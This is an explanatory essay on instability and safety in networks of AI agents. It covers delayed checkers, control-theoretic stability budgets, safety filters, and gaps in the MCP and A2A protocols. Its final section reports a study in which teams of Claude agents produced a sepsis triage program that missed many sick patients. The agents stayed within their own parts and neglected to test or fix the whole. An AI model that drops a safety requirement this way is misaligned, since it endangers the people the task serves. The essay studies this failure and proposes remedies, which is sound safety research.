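A test result is useful only while the tested behaviour lasts. A maker can replace the model behind an agent at any time, and an agent's stored memories can change what it does without any update. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the strategies of adaptive agents as variables of the system, not fixed settings. One of its examples is Q-learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions work best. A single program using Q-learning finds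 the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning at the same time can cycle without ever settling.

### A checker that corrects too late

*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models agents that discuss a claim in rounds while a checker corrects them. Each belief is a number, and its error is how far it is above or below the truth. In every round, an agent's belief moves towards its neighbours' beliefs, a few of which are always true. The checker also corrects the agent's belief in proportion to its error δ rounds earlier.

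Itkin separates the errors across the network into independent patterns, such as all agents being wrong in the same direction. Each pattern follows

next error = a × current error − s × error δ rounds ago.

Here a is the share of the error that would remain after one round of discussion without the checker, and s is the strength of the correction. For a between 0 and 1 and a delay of one round, the error dies away if s is below 1. With a delay of two rounds, s must be below

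½ × (√(a² + 4) − a),

which is about 0.68 for a = 0.8. Above the limit, the error swings from one side of the truth to the other, and the swings grow.

Suppose a and s are both 0.8 and the error has been 1 for several rounds. With a delay of two rounds, the error goes to 0, then −0.8, then −1.44, because the checker keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. By the seventh round it has swung back to +1.66. With a delay of one round, the error also overshoots to −0.8, but its next peak is only 0.61 and the swings fade.

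The table extends this example to longer delays. Its last column adds faulty agents that raise the error by 0.1 in every round. If the network is stable, the error settles at 0.1/(1 − a + s), so a stronger correction leaves a smaller error.

| Delay | Correction strength must stay below | Length of one swing at the limit | Lasting error stays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.00 | 5.4 rounds | 0.08 |
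| 2 rounds | 0.68 | 8.5 rounds | 0.11 |
| 3 rounds | 0.53 | 11.3 rounds | 0.14 |
| 5 rounds | 0.39 | 16.5 rounds | 0.17 |

A late checker therefore has to correct more gently and accept more lasting error. In this example, a correction weaker than 0.2 is safe at any delay, because a and s add up to less than one and each new error is smaller than the largest recent one. If discussion hardly reduces the error by itself, a is close to 1 and almost no correction is safe at every delay. The strongest safe correction then roughly halves each time a long delay doubles, much as a late car has to use weaker weights.

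Late messages between the agents can cause the same instability even without a checker. In one of Itkin's examples, each round of discussion would remove 74 percent of an error if the agents reacted to current beliefs. When they react to beliefs two rounds old, the error swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 5 percent per round.

These conditions concern whether a whole network settles over time, not whether a disturbance grows from one agent to the next along a chain. Itkin assumes that any two connected agents influence each other equally, but notes that with one-way influence, a disturbance can grow temporarily even in a network that eventually settles. A string-unstable line of cars behaves this way, so a network of agents could stay below Itkin's limit, or a similar one, and still amplify disturbances.

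### Tests of the delay limit

Itkin first simulated ten agents, two of them fixed at the truth, with a checker whose push levelled off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, oscillation began 1.7 percent above the predicted limit, at the first strength tested beyond it. This supports the formula for simulated agents of this kind.

The next experiment added language models to the feedback loop. Three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions, and code outside the models calculated a suggested correction equal to half of an earlier error. The agents were instructed to follow the suggested correction and the other agents' estimates, and to use no outside knowledge. A correction of one half is well within the limit when there is no delay, but it is too strong with a delay of five rounds, which lowers the limit to about 0.28.

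With the long delay, the average estimate went clearly above and below the true value in at least 96 percent of runs for five of the six models tested, and in 58 percent for Mistral-Nemo. Without the delay, this happened in at most 4 percent of runs for any model. But the outside code had the true answers and set the strength of the corrections, so the experiment shows that language models can pass on a late correction, not that a real checker would produce one of this kind.

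A larger study by Itkin, which came closer to ordinary use, tested whether the share of false answers varied more when the checker saw older answers, but the results were inconclusive. The study used 400 factual questions from two collections, with a language model as the checker. Three agents discussed each question for 47 rounds with four others that always gave wrong answers. The checker saw either the latest answers or those from five rounds earlier.

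The agents often declined to answer, which left gaps in the scores. Depending on how the gaps are filled, the delay changed variability by between −0.21 and +0.21 for one collection and between −0.14 and +0.13 for the other. The variability of a single run cannot exceed 0.5 on this scale, so the delay could have made the answers much steadier or much less steady. Questions with numerical answers would reduce this scoring problem, provided a real checker supplied the corrections.

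### A stability budget that no agent can check alone

Discussion and checking are not the only sources of delay and change. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an agent inside a control loop that can adjust a controller's settings, switch between controllers, call tools, rearrange its own workflow and revise its goals. Control theory has a stability condition for each of these abilities by itself. Eslami and Yu combine them into one budget. Leaving out the terms for workflow and goals, it reads

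γ > A + Bτ + (ln ν)/T.

The left side, γ, is the rate at which the system would settle if the agent changed nothing. On the right, A is how much adjusting the settings reduces that rate, τ is the total delay and B is how much each second of delay reduces it. Each switch can multiply a measure of the error by up to ν, and T is the average time between switches.

Suppose γ is 0.5 per second, adjustment uses up 0.2, and a delay of two seconds at B = 0.1 uses up another 0.2. That leaves 0.1 for switching. If a switch can enlarge the error measure by half, the agent must wait just over four seconds on average between switches (ln 1.5 / 0.1 ≈ 4.05). A delay of three seconds uses up 0.3, which leaves nothing for switching, so the condition fails however rarely the agent switches.

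A system that fails the condition may still be stable. In a simulation with two controllers and no delay or adjustment, the theoretical minimum time between switches was 1.30 seconds, but about 1.2 seconds was enough in practice. Switching faster than that made the system unstable, even though each controller was stable by itself.

If one maker's agent adjusts the settings and another maker's agent supplies a slow tool, neither can check the whole budget. Converter makers can divide a similar budget because the grid operator can calculate each one's share. Eslami and Yu propose a shared budget or a supervisor for agents, but they analyse only a single agent and leave how to divide the budget to later work.

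Du and Chan avoid part of the problem by keeping the language model out of the fast control loop. They recommend a design in which a conventional controller keeps the system stable and the model acts as a slow supervisor that changes targets or limits. Much of the theory of unreliable networks then applies, with the model's response time treated as a delay and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setting.

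A wrong answer is harder to account for. If the model's setting is never more than a known amount from the ideal one, engineers can calculate how far the system may stray. For example, if each unit of error in the setting changes the controller's command by at most 2 units, a setting error of at most 0.5 changes the command by at most 1. Nobody can yet establish such a limit on the setting error for language models, and a model's confidence is a poor guide because it can be high when the answer is wrong. Du and Chan consider this missing limit the most important open theoretical problem in the field. Eslami and Yu face the same problem because their budget requires limits on how strongly an agent's decisions affect the system, and these are hard to establish for a language model.

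Until such a bound exists, engineers can put a conventional program between the model and the machine to correct unsafe proposals. Du and Chan list designs for robot swarms in which such a filter prevents collisions. They regard this as the only approach to coordinating many agents that offers a real safety guarantee today. But a filter that prevents collisions may still let swings grow within the range it permits.

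### Fast agents that run on the same models

Hammond and colleagues count destabilising dynamics among the main risks of systems with many AI agents. Their best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Researchers widely accept that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash, though later studies concluded that they did not cause it. The programs acted much faster than their human supervisors, who had little time to intervene.

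In networks of AI agents, similarity may be a greater danger than difference. If many agents run on a few widely used models, they may respond to the same news in the same way at the same time. Identical cars have a milder version of this problem, since they all amplify disturbances most at the same frequency. A company that uses agents from several makers gains little variety if they all run on the same model.

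The evidence is still limited. Most of the studies that Hammond and colleagues review use simple learning programs in small, abstract games. These programs can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, and chaos becomes more common as the number of programs grows. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic behaviour in leading AI systems.

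They suggest that regulators could require a pause when a system leaves its normal range, just as exchanges already pause trading. For the most important systems, regulators could also limit how often agents learn, control when models are updated, or cap the number of agents that interact. These are all rules about behaviour, which the protocols that now connect agents mostly do not cover.

### What agent protocols require

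The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, links agents to tools and data, while Agent2Agent, or A2A, links agents to one another. The latest version of MCP appeared on 28 July 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support it. Tencent is connecting its WeChat app to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers through A2A, so agents from different makers already work together in products.

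Both protocols cover message format well but cover the other three kinds of requirement used for vehicles only partly or not at all.

| Kind of requirement | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Requests, tool names, protocol version | Agent descriptions, tasks, messages, results |
| Meaning and timing | How long a client may reuse a result | Named states for a task, such as working or rejected |
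| Behaviour of one agent | Left to applications and gateways | Left to each maker |
| Joint testing | Tests of each software kit against the specification | An integration testing kit |

A2A's named states help agents establish what their messages mean. An agent that refuses a task can mark it as rejected, so the other side need not guess what silence means. But the states do not define a message's content. If a supplier's agent reports a demand of 500 units, its partner still has to know whether that figure is a forecast or a count of orders. Truck makers had to settle a similar question about requested deceleration.

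MCP's new time limits specify how long a client may reuse a list or a document, but not how old the information was when the server sent it, which is the delay that matters for stability.

Neither protocol limits how strongly an agent may react. One of A2A's principles is that agents work together without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. A tester can still check an agent's stability by sending it varying requests and measuring its replies, much as researchers have tested production cars. Grid operators also require sealed models, which hide their internal workings, for joint simulation, but A2A has no equivalent.

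MCP makes rate limits easier to apply. Each request now includes its method in a header, so a gateway (a program that passes traffic between agents and tools) can count requests without reading their contents. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes a rate limiter. However, a rate limit does not restrict the size of an order, so an agent that sends one order a week stays well within the limit even if the order is ten times too large.

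A person could stop such an order. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. Waiting for approval also adds delay, so this safeguard suits rare, large actions better than frequent corrections.

Format testing has improved. The official MCP software kit for the Ruby programming language passes every scored conformance test, according to the Model Context Protocol's blog. MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* adds that a proposed change to the standard now needs test scenarios before it becomes final. Such scenarios might have caught the two readings of one rule that the truck makers discovered in Spain. But they only check whether software follows the specification, so two agents can pass them all and still amplify each other's orders.

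MCP's rules also require at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature. This protects connections from sudden protocol changes, but a maker can still change the model behind an agent overnight, which can change how the agent responds to every message.

### When nobody checks the whole

Groups of agents can also fail without any growing disturbance. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The first task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

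The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the budget, and the teams usually gave up more safety. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal meant treating 27 of them, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 across all 100 patients. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14.

| Claude model | Sepsis cases caught by the team's program, compared with a single agent's |
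|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points fewer |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points fewer |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points fewer |
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 points fewer |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point fewer |

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

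Each programmer could complete its own part as instructed while the whole program remained unsafe. No error had to grow as it passed from agent to agent, so a limit on each agent's gain would not have helped. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but neither the chat nor mutual review worked reliably. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and one programmer had the authority to change any part of the program to meet them.

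All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model, so differences between makers cannot explain the failures. The study also gives no reason to expect better models to remove them. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility appeared there too, but it consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.
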